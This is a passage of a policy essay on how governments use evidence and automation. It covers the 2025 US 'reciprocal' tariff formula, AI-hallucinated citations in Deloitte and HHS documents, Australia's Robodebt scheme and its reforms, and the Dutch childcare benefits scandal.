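Defenders of trials also make a good case against going back to intuition. An official's hunch, too, is based on experience from another place or time, and it has no comparison group. A government can repeat a trial in a few of its own districts before paying for the policy everywhere. This would probably have revealed the problem in Bangladesh, but not the one in California, because a small trial needs only a few extra teachers and can hire good ones. To find a shortage that appears only at full scale, a government has to expand the policy in stages and keep measuring.

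Good evidence doesn't guarantee a good choice either. According to *What works and what really works*, a paper on nutrition policy, India's government persistently sidelined the Tamil Nadu programme in favour of its own national scheme, which was much less cost-effective.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

Trials at least measure something. On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs, or taxes on imports, of between 10% and 50% on goods from nearly every country, and the evidence for the individual rates was a formula. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) published it:

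Δτ = (x − m) / (ε × φ × m)

Here *m* is what the United States imports from a country, *x* is what it exports there, and Δτ is the tariff to be added. The elasticity, ε, is an estimate of how strongly imports respond to their price, so a value of −4 means that a 1% price rise cuts imports by 4%. The pass-through, φ, is an estimate of how much of a tariff ends up in the price, so at 0.25 a 10% tariff raises the price by 2.5%. Multiplying the tariff by φ, ε and *m* gives the resulting fall in imports, and the formula finds the tariff at which imports would fall to the level of exports.

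USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* defines ε as a negative number but sets it at 4, evidently leaving out the minus sign. It sets φ at 0.25. Since −4 × 0.25 is −1, the two terms cancel, and the tariff is the trade deficit divided by imports. In 2024 the United States imported $439 billion of goods from China and had a deficit of $295 billion, which gives 67%. Trump presented 67% as the level of China's barriers to American goods and said he would charge about half, 34%. *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that countries with which the United States had no deficit still got the minimum 10% tariff.

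USTR said that calculating the effect of tens of thousands of tariffs, regulations and taxes in each country would be "complex, if not impossible", so it used the trade deficit as a proxy. When the journalist James Surowiecki worked out the short version of the formula, a White House spokesman replied that "we literally calculated tariff and non tariff barriers" and linked to USTR's explanation. But The Dispatch noted that the explanation begins by describing the tariff needed to balance trade, not those barriers. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also defended the formula on television.

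The trade deficit is a poor proxy for trade barriers, just as healthcare costs are a poor proxy for medical need, because too many other things affect it. Brent Neiman, a University of Chicago economist who co-wrote one of the papers USTR cited, made this point about deficits in a *New York Times* article reprinted as The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Trump White House cited my research to justify tariffs* (2025). Americans spend more on Sri Lankan clothes than Sri Lankans spend on American medicines and gas turbines, he wrote, because of what each country is good at making and how rich it is. The figures also left out services, in which the United States has a surplus of nearly $300 billion. For Indonesia, the formula implied barriers equivalent to a tariff of about 64%. The World Trade Organization puts Indonesia's average tariff at 5.3%, so other barriers would have to be enormous to make up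 the difference.

Neiman also objected to how USTR used his own results. He and his co-authors had found that a 20% tariff made American importers pay nearly 19% more, a pass-through of about 95%. USTR instead cited the same paper's finding that shop prices rose much less. AEI explains that the formula should use the pass-through to import prices, because its elasticity measures how imports respond to those prices. AEI replaced 0.25 with 0.945 and got no tariff above 14%. The rate for Lesotho, a small country in southern Africa, fell from 50% to 13.2%. Neiman would have preferred to scrap the policy, but advised the government at least to divide its results by four.

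That advice takes USTR's elasticity for granted. USTR itself mentions recent evidence that the long-run figure is nearer 2 and says it chose 4 to be conservative, since a larger number gives lower tariffs. The rate for China changes a great deal depending on which pair of values goes in:

| Elasticity (ε) | Pass-through (φ) | Tariff that would balance trade | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.25 | 67% | 34% (announced) |
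| −4 | 0.945 | 18% | 9% (raised to the 10% minimum) |
| −2 | 0.945 | 36% | 18% |
| −2 | 0.25 | 134% | 67% |

The papers USTR cited could support a rate of 10%, 18%, 34% or 67%. Because the published values cancel exactly, the government would have announced the same rates without looking at the research.

Later measurements support Neiman on pass-through. In *The Incidence of Tariffs*, Gopinath and Neiman (2025) estimated it at 94% for the 2025 tariffs and 80% for those of 2018–2019, and they think the newer figure is probably higher because less time had passed. They wrote the disputed paper, so they are not neutral, but the New York Fed's *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026) also found that nearly 90% of the burden fell on American firms and consumers. The New York Fed's *How Fast Do Tariffs Pass Through into Consumer Prices?* (2026) found that each extra percentage point of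 tariff raises the price of consumer goods by about a quarter of a percent after a year. That is close to the formula's 0.25, but the formula needed the effect on what importers pay, not on what shoppers pay.

USTR also assumed that wider effects on the economy were small enough to ignore, but Gopinath and Neiman's figures suggest that shifts in trade between countries were not. China's share of American goods imports fell from about 12% at the end of 2024 to 8% in September 2025, while India and Vietnam gained, so some of the deficit probably just moved to other countries. However, the dollar fell, although most models had predicted it would rise and critics had warned it might.

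The formula's rates hardly took effect. The stock market crashed after the announcement, and within days the White House suspended the higher rates for most countries to allow time for negotiation. The replacement rates that August had little to do with the formula. Lesotho's fell from 50% to 15%, and Switzerland's rose from 31% to 39%.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ended this set of tariffs, ruling six to three that the emergency-powers law Trump had used does not allow a president to impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The American Society of International Law (ASIL) explains that the case was about presidential power, so even a perfect formula would not have changed the ruling. By August the government had processed nearly $100 billion in refunds, according to Open Magazine's *Why is the US Refunding $100 Billion in Trump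 Tariffs?*.

Trump responded to the ruling by using another law to impose a single 10% tariff from February to July 2026. A trade court ruled against that tariff too, in May, and the administration has appealed. James (2026), in *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*, describes a suit that importers filed on 2 December to protect their claims to more than $31 billion. Any refund would go to the importers, who don't have to share it with customers who paid higher prices. Economists who studied the tariffs measured prices and trade, so their work shows who paid but not whether Americans came to trust official calculations less.

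### References to studies that nobody wrote

The works USTR cited were real, but language models can produce convincing references to works that don't exist. Some of these references have appeared in reports that governments commissioned or wrote.

The best-documented case is from Australia, where the employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. When the department published the 237-page report, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of. Rudge told the press he knew at once that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

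In a letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained how this happened. The employment department had agreed to the use of an AI tool for analysing computer code. The errors arose at the end of the project, when Deloitte's team used language models to complete and format references from its source list and draft citations, and to shorten its summary of a Federal Court case. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The corrected report disclosed the use of AI and removed several references, along with a quotation that the judge in the case had never written.

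Deloitte told the finance department that its staff had reviewed the output in line with their training and company policy. Six weeks later, in a formal apology to the employment department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The trade publication CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte and the department both maintained that the substance of the report was unaffected. This may be true, since the models seem to have been used after the analysis was finished, but readers can't easily check if they can't rely on the footnotes. The apology acknowledges Deloitte's "position of trust" with the department, but it doesn't measure trust, and it concerns a client's trust in a contractor rather than the public's trust in government.

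Deloitte soon had a similar problem in Canada. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a report for a provincial government on the shortage of nurses and doctors that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers.

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) included false references in the new conditions for its teen pregnancy prevention grants. The conditions required every grantee to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the plaintiffs checked the seven footnotes supporting the idea and found that two of the cited articles did not exist. Three more had real authors but the wrong journals, and the real articles that HHS might have meant did not support its claims. One of those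 articles was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on the decisions of adolescents.

The judge, Christopher Cooper, wrote in August that such references are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The pattern of errors suggests but does not prove that someone at HHS used a chatbot. Cooper accepted that the department may hold its own views about preventing teen pregnancy, but not that it may impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions on grants. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) and *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) also report that the ruling blocked changes to the programme.

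The law reserves three-quarters of the programme's money for copying approaches that rigorous studies have already found effective. HHS conceded in its notice that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy, so there was little to study. Crosscheck concludes that the false references appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none existed. A careless official who asked a chatbot for supporting studies could have produced the same result as a dishonest one. Either way, the department seems to have chosen the policy first and looked for evidence afterwards, which a language model makes much easier.

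Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, counts five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments and says they raise concerns about accountability. Those concerns are reasonable, but they aren't a finding about public trust. The errors may become rarer as models improve. Deloitte's tool used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were already old by 2026, and in November the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references may be a thing of the past. But the HHS notices had appeared only five months earlier, and a better model would not have helped with the footnotes that cited real research for claims it didn't support, since a person has to open the article to catch those.

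### Summarising what the public said

Language models have an easier task in consultation tools, because they work on a fixed set of replies and officials can check the summary against the originals. The clearest measured benefit comes from the British government's Consult, which sorted replies to the water review quickly and fairly accurately. The published figures cover time, cost and agreement with experts, but not whether the people who replied trusted the summary or whether the government made a better decision about water.

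Agreement on themes also does not show whether a tool has caught a point that only one person raised. Such points matter because officials hold consultations partly to hear what they have overlooked. If Bangladesh had consulted the public on its nutrition programme, thousands of replies might have supported feeding children better and one might have mentioned that mothers-in-law control the food. A tool could sort nearly all of those replies correctly and still miss the one about mothers-in-law, which the planners needed to read.

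## How did Robodebt fail, and what has Australia changed since?

Officials planned Australia's Robodebt scheme to recover money the government had overpaid to benefit recipients who declared too little income. They did not consult any outside organisation that worked with people on benefits. Over more than four years, the scheme demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. "Robodebt" is a nickname, and Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, lists four official names for successive versions of the scheme, all of which estimated people's earnings in the same way.

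### From a tax record to a debt

Australian benefits depend on what recipients earn each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little or nothing. Recipients therefore declare their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office holds the total that each employer reports paying them over a year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits at the time, had compared the two sets of figures for years. Where they disagreed, it picked the files that looked most likely to contain an overpayment, about 20,000 a year. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details of each payment.

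Robodebt cut out most of that work. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later explained the steps in an overview that the law blog barnoldlaw reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). A computer compared the yearly figure with the recipient's declarations. If they differed, DHS sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not disprove the employer's figure or agreed with it, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. This is called *income averaging*. If the averaged income for a fortnight was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system treated the excess benefit as a debt.

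Suppose a woman earns $13,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. Australia's tax year starts in July, so the tax office records $13,000 for that year. She truthfully declares no earnings while she is on benefits. Averaging divides $13,000 by 26 and assigns $500 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no job. For illustration, assume a benefit that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.) The false debt is:

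($500 − $150) × 0.50 = $175 a fortnight

$175 × 13 fortnights = $2,275

DHS also added a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee, so she might get a bill for $2,502.50.

Suppose a man earns $500 every fortnight of the year, claims the same benefit throughout and declares none of his earnings. He really has been overpaid $4,550. His employer also reports $13,000, so his yearly total is the same as the woman's, although she did everything right. An officer could have told the two cases apart by asking both employers for payslips.

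The result also depended on the dates the employer reported. If the woman's employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, averaging would have put $1,000 in each of those fortnights and nothing in the others, and she would have had no debt. But employers did not have to report a period more precise than the tax year, and accurate dates would not have helped casual workers whose shifts changed from week to week. Averaging was least accurate for people on benefits who took part-time and casual work, as the law encouraged them to do. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage such work.

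### Proving a negative

Before Robodebt, DHS had to establish that a debt existed. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by making recipients disprove the debt, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. DHS had said on its website that they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits.

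Others never saw the letter, because DHS had sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. People who did log in could make things worse for themselves by confirming the yearly total the website showed them. The total was often correct, but the website did not warn them that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online version had covered.

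DHS had good reason to expect this. In its 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond to its attempts to contact them. DHS had an even clearer warning in 2014, before the scheme began, when it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that just over 95% of the averaged debts were different. Some of the differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95% of these people owed nothing, but it does show that averaging nearly always gave the wrong amount.

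In the public argument about errors, DHS announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, which DHS denied. Neither figure measured how often the debts were wrong, because the 80% included false debts as well as real ones.

### The warnings

The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits law, opposed the idea from the start. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, was briefed that the plan would need new legislation, and he approved further work on it. The version that went to a Cabinet committee the next month did not mention averaging. It stated that officials would assess income as before and that no legislation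 was necessary. The committee approved it on 25 March, as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The Commission explained why leaving out the legal problem was convenient. A law permitting income averaging would have had to change the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them, and Parliament and the public would probably have opposed it.

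In September 2016, DHS went from a trial on about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January 2017 the media were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, to explain what was wrong with averaging. Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, had taken her concerns to her managers and then to the head of the department. Tudge made some changes, but kept the averaging and the reversed burden of proof. He also used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission judged an abuse of his power. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor, but he did not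 order a full review.

Government departments misled or ignored the institutions that might have stopped the scheme. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017, DSS first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then supplied it with a false explanation. The Ombudsman concluded that the system followed the law, and ministers quoted his report for the next two years. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to benefit decisions, set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them. DHS corrected those people's cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

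Terry Carney, a law professor who had made one of these decisions as a tribunal member, set out the legal objections in a 2018 article. In response, DSS asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm agreed with him in a draft that August. DSS paid the bill but never asked for a final version or acted on the draft.

### Court cases and costs

DHS changed course only after recipients sued in the Federal Court. Ms Masterton was the first, in February 2019. Government lawyers warned DHS that its case was weak, so it recalculated her debt from other evidence, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady earnings. The government settled with Amato and accepted a court declaration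 to that effect. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaged tax data alone.

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a total of more than 500,000 victims, which may include people whose debts the government cancelled before they had paid anything.

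The scheme also made a net loss of $565 million. The government budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion but got about $406 million, and it spent $971 million setting up, running and closing the scheme. The planners assumed that the hundreds of thousands of unexamined mismatches contained hundreds of thousands of debts worth recovering. But officers had already been examining the most promising files each year, and those had probably yielded most of the money. The savings forecast, like the fraud models trained on people whom officials had chosen to investigate, relied on selected cases as if they were typical.

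A class action on behalf of recipients began in November 2019. The government settled it a year later, on the day set for trial, for $112 million. The claimants' lawyers successfully appealed because the settlement did not reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further $548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of it, or $3,800 each on average, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

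According to SBS, the scheme cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total. The written-off debts and the two settlements add up to about that much, so much of the total may be money that people never owed. The Commission's figure of $565 million counts running costs and savings, and predates the second settlement.

### Who was to blame?

After a change of government, Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission from August 2022. In her July 2023 report, she called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She also found that there was very little welfare fraud, although ministers had long talked as if it were common. Witnesses who came forward told her they had lost faith in government, but their testimony can't show how far trust fell across the country.

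Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Commission's report, found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because their admissions to its investigators were not admissible in a criminal trial.

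The anti-corruption commission found that the other four had not acted corruptly. They included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed DHS when the scheme began. Holmes had concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the missing legal advice. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the new findings clear him of misleading Cabinet. But the finding that he was not corrupt does not settle the broader question of whether he should have asked about the advice.

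The nickname suggests that a robot was to blame. Separating the software from the decisions around it gives a different picture:

| Stage | What the software did | What officials knew or chose |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | Matched tax records with benefit records | Treated a mismatch as a probable debt and went back about five years |
| Contacting people | Took recipients through an online form | Left the compliance team's phone number off the letters, so that people would have to use the website |
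| Calculating debts | Spread the yearly figure evenly | Knew that averaging rarely matched a manual calculation, and had legal advice against it |
| Launching the system | Sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice | Started before evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on users |

Only the last row lists ordinary software faults. The averaging worked as officials intended, so a program without bugs would have produced the same unlawful debts.

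The scheme's history is a rough test of how much the automation mattered. In 2015, before the online system existed, DHS staff handled the cases and also used averaging when people did not reply. In early 2017 Tudge required staff to take a manual step before any averaging. Over the next three financial years, DHS still used averaging in 52% to 66% of its debt calculations. About 929,000 of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews belonged to versions that began in or after early 2017, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). Adding a person did not make the debts lawful, because that person applied the same rule.

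Automation made a scheme of this size possible. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to work through the 866,857 mismatches in the original plan, and the promised savings depended on doing without officers. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Holmes's view that the original automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that the machine did not fail and that people failed to understand its limits. These views partly agree, since people decided to remove the human element. But Ilyushina's explanation is too generous to the officials, some of whom understood the limits quite well and hid them.

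Calling Robodebt an algorithm failure also suggests the wrong remedy. In 2017 the Ombudsman examined the system's business rules and was satisfied that it calculated debts accurately from the information it had. Checking only whether a program follows its rules will not reveal that the rules are unlawful.

### Which lessons became law?

Many of the Commission's recommendations address how the warnings got lost. It recommended that Cabinet proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the point, and that departments not leave unwelcome advice in draft. It also recommended that the replacement tribunal publish its important benefit decisions and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The government accepted all the numbered recommendations, some only in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried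 out those on the budget process and the Ombudsman, and considers them sufficient to prevent a repeat of the misconduct it found.

Changes to payroll data may matter just as much. Most employers now send pay information to the tax office through Single Touch Payroll, and Services Australia uses that information to pre-fill recipients' income reports. This removes much of the need to guess fortnightly earnings from a yearly total and catches mistakes before they become debts.

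The government has been much slower to regulate automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations directly about them, both worded cautiously. Recommendation 17.1 is that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. People should have a clear way to seek a review, departments should explain on their websites how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 is that it consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated systems for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. That list omits lawfulness, although Robodebt's most basic defect was that it was unlawful. An auditor could therefore follow recommendation 17.2 and still not check whether a system is lawful, which was the Ombudsman's mistake in 2017.

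The government accepted both in November 2023 and promised a comprehensive framework. It chose to regulate automation rather than abandon it, arguing that automated decisions can make services faster and cheaper, and that a single legal framework would keep those benefits while opening the systems to scrutiny. It also promised people a right to ask for meaningful information about automated decisions that use their personal data. But it rejected Holmes's suggestion to repeal the exemption that keeps Cabinet documents out of freedom of information requests, saying that ministers need to argue frankly in private and then defend the result together. That is a serious reason, though the same secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to discover that a Cabinet paper has left something out.

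The Attorney-General's Department then held a public consultation, which drew more than 40 submissions and 20 short survey responses, according to the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. No general law had followed by September 2026, when Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill.

Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to reveal where they use automated decisions, give people a quick and genuine right of review, and let a human oversee and override any high-risk decision.

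Chaney says that the Royal Commission recommended a legislated framework and that its absence is harming vulnerable people. Holmes only asked the government to consider one, which may help explain how ministers could accept the recommendation and still have no law three years later. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) says there is still no government commitment to safeguards. That overlooks the promise of November 2023, although benefit claimants cannot rely on that promise in court.

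To support the bill, Chaney cites a survey of more than 760 people in her constituency. More than 80% were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to make decisions about them, and nearly 80% wanted mandatory rules. People who answer an MP's survey on this subject are probably more worried than average, so the figures are weak evidence of what Australians in general think.

Carney, whose article prompted DSS to seek advice in 2018, doubts that legal reform will be enough. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the new arrangements protect individual rights better and might catch some systemic harm, but do little about the deeper causes. Holmes similarly wrote that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day. Robodebt was already unlawful, yet officials ran it for years. A new statute would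 have helped mainly by making the rules public, so that an outsider could have spotted the averaging in 2015 instead of piecing it together from debt notices.

### Aged care and other systems

The first big test of these lessons has been the Integrated Assessment Tool. Home-care assessors must accept its results, whereas Robodebt staff could cancel a debt when someone produced payslips.

In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his concern that assessors cannot change a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee went further the next month. In its interim report, the committee called for immediate changes to the law so that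 assessors could override the tool, and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care.

There is a reasonable case for a binding score, because it is consistent and assessors who can raise any result will face pressure from families to do so. But a binding score leaves no remedy when the form misses something important. Letting assessors override the score with a written reason, and having the department count and study the overrides, would keep most of the consistency and show where the tool goes wrong.

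The government has chosen a narrower option, a review route for exceptional circumstances that it expects to begin in January 2027. Chaney says the government gave way only after a revolt in the Senate, and that the fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". Its reach will depend largely on how officials interpret those words. If scores are slightly too low for thousands of people, no single case may look clearly incorrect, although together they would amount to a serious error.

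The change also applies only to aged care. Chaney warns that the same thing could happen in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, and The Medical Republic lists the scheme among the services where automated decisions are spreading. An error there could be as serious as one in home care, because a person's budget may determine whether they have help to wash or leave the house.

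Job seekers face automation closer to Robodebt, because it takes money away from them. The employment department hired Deloitte to provide independent assurance about the system that automates their penalties. Deloitte supplied the invented references during that review, without properly checking the output of another automated system.

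## How did the Dutch childcare benefits scandal happen?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software mainly chose which claims an official should check, whereas Robodebt's software calculated the debts. The bills that ruined Dutch families came from a harsh repayment rule and from officials who treated mistakes as fraud. Accounts of the scandal often don't separate the effects of the software, the rule and the officials' decisions. Despite its title, Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the best-known report on the algorithm, describes the algorithm as a small but important part of the scandal and does not argue that it caused all the harm.

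### A benefit paid on estimates

Since 2005, the Dutch state has helped working and studying parents pay for a registered nursery or childminder. According to Amnesty, the state covers up to 96% of the cost for the poorest families and a third for the richest. Parents must always pay the rest themselves and be able to prove that they did.

*Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, 2022) explains how the tax authority calculated the childcare benefit. The amount depended on the number of children, the hours of care, the hourly price and the parents' income. The authority capped the price and the hours, and the hours also depended on how much the parents worked. It paid in advance, so parents had to estimate these figures for the year ahead and report every change. The authority fixed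 the final amount only after assessing their income tax.

A mother who lost shifts at work or moved her child to a cheaper nursery could easily receive too much money without being dishonest. The benefit renewed automatically every year, so an old estimate could carry over, and the authority could reopen an award up to five years later.

Paying first and checking later also attracted criminals. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed housing and healthcare benefits in their names and sent them home. The outcry led the tax authority to take a much harder line on childcare benefits too.

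### The risk classification model

The tax authority began using its *risk classification model* in 2013. It trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and retrained it as new examples came in. Each training run produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. The model then gave every application or change a score between 0 and 1. The Dutch data protection authority later obtained eight of the scorecards, and its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020) is the most detailed account of how the model worked.

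Each month, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring cases by hand. The tax authority described this as checking every case that scored above 0.8 and then the next highest. The head of the benefits division said the aim was to catch errors while the authority was still paying advances, so that parents would not face a large bill later. This was a sensible aim, because a parent would have owed much less if a mistake was found within months rather than two years later.

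One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The tax authority said that it had used this since 2013, and the surviving documents confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. Foreign nationality raised the score, but not enough on its own to put anyone near the top. Foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. The model had no indicator for lawful residence, which officials could look up directly, and used nationality as a proxy. This cast suspicion on foreign parents who were living there lawfully. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. By then the tax authority had already dropped the indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors.

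A high score could delay the parent's payment and usually led to a request for documents. The official who received the case could not see which indicators had raised the score. Had the official known, for example, that a claim stood out because the nursery was 80 kilometres from the family's home, they could have asked about that. Instead, they had to search the whole file for something wrong, and because the benefit was based on estimates, there was often something to find.

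The model probably selected only a minority of the tens of thousands of parents who were victims of the scandal. If staff checked 100 cases every month, they checked about 8,000 before the authority stopped using the model in 2019. The total would be higher if more than 100 cases a month scored above 0.8.

### One mistake, a whole year's benefit

Article 26 of the 2005 benefits law made parents liable for "the entire amount of the recovery". The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, explains that the tax authority read this as "all or nothing". However her claim came to be checked, a parent who could not prove some of the childcare hours or part of her own contribution had to repay the benefit for the whole year, even if she had acted in good faith.

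Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the state pays 90%, or €9,000. The mother should pay the remaining €1,000 but can prove she paid only €800. A proportionate rule would count €9,800 of genuine costs, give her 90% of that (€8,820), and ask for €180 back. The tax authority would ask for the full €9,000, or €45,000 if she had made the same mistake for five years. A richer family with the same nursery bill and a one-third benefit would owe only €3,333 for the year, so the rule was hardest on the people least able to pay.

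The all-or-nothing rule explains the size of the bills better than the model does. Even a mother whom officials had picked at random would have owed €9,000 under it. Under a proportionate rule, a mother whom the model had flagged partly because of her nationality would still have suffered discrimination, a delay and some paperwork, but she would have owed €180.

The law was harsh because it left officials no usable way to reduce a debt in cases of hardship. Before it passed, advisers at the Council of State warned against leaving out a hardship clause, while the Council for the Judiciary feared that such a clause would bring more appeals. The clause Parliament adopted was too narrow to help these parents.

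But the wording of Article 26 did not clearly require the all-or-nothing approach. It could just mean that the authority must collect an overpayment in full, which in the example is €180. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, and won there until 23 October 2019, when the court changed its interpretation and required the authority to act proportionately. Parliament did not widen the hardship clause until the following summer, so the judges made this change under the old law and could presumably have made it years earlier.

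### Gross negligence and the blacklist

Parents with a debt could normally ask for a personal payment plan, which set payments by what they could afford and cancelled the rest. The tax authority refused these plans to people it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority applied this label by default to suspected fraudsters who owed more than €3,000, to get through thousands of requests faster. The size of a debt is poor evidence of dishonesty, especially because the all-or-nothing rule could turn a €180 mistake into a €9,000 debt.

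Citing a parliamentary inquiry, the Venice Commission reports that 25,000 to 35,000 people received the label between 2012 and 2019, and that it was unjustified in 94% of cases. The unjustified cases include those in which officials had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parents what it was. The authority lacked proper grounds for treating these people as guilty, though not all of them were necessarily innocent.

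The authority also kept a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud, called the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV). Enbergs and colleagues found that several divisions entered and changed suspicions under different standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had recorded a suspicion or acted on it. Debt collectors also misread a tick box marked "1x1", which meant that a case needed further assessment. They took it to mean proven fraud and refused those parents a personal payment plan.

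No algorithm made that mistake, but software and officials did reinforce each other, because the authority's list of suspects and its risk models fed into each other.

### The fraud team

Some of the worst treatment began with tips about nurseries and childminding agencies. In 2013 the tax authority set up an anti-fraud team, CAF, to pursue organisations that helped people cheat. The team assumed that 80% of the parents involved were cheating. In one investigation, CAF 11, the authority unlawfully stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, but eventually found no fraud. The authority said the team sometimes looked up parents' risk scores for background but did not use the model to choose its cases.

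Officials also searched their databases by nationality. After a tip about 120 to 150 Ghanaian citizens, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, according to Amnesty. This required no machine learning and was a much cruder form of profiling than the model.

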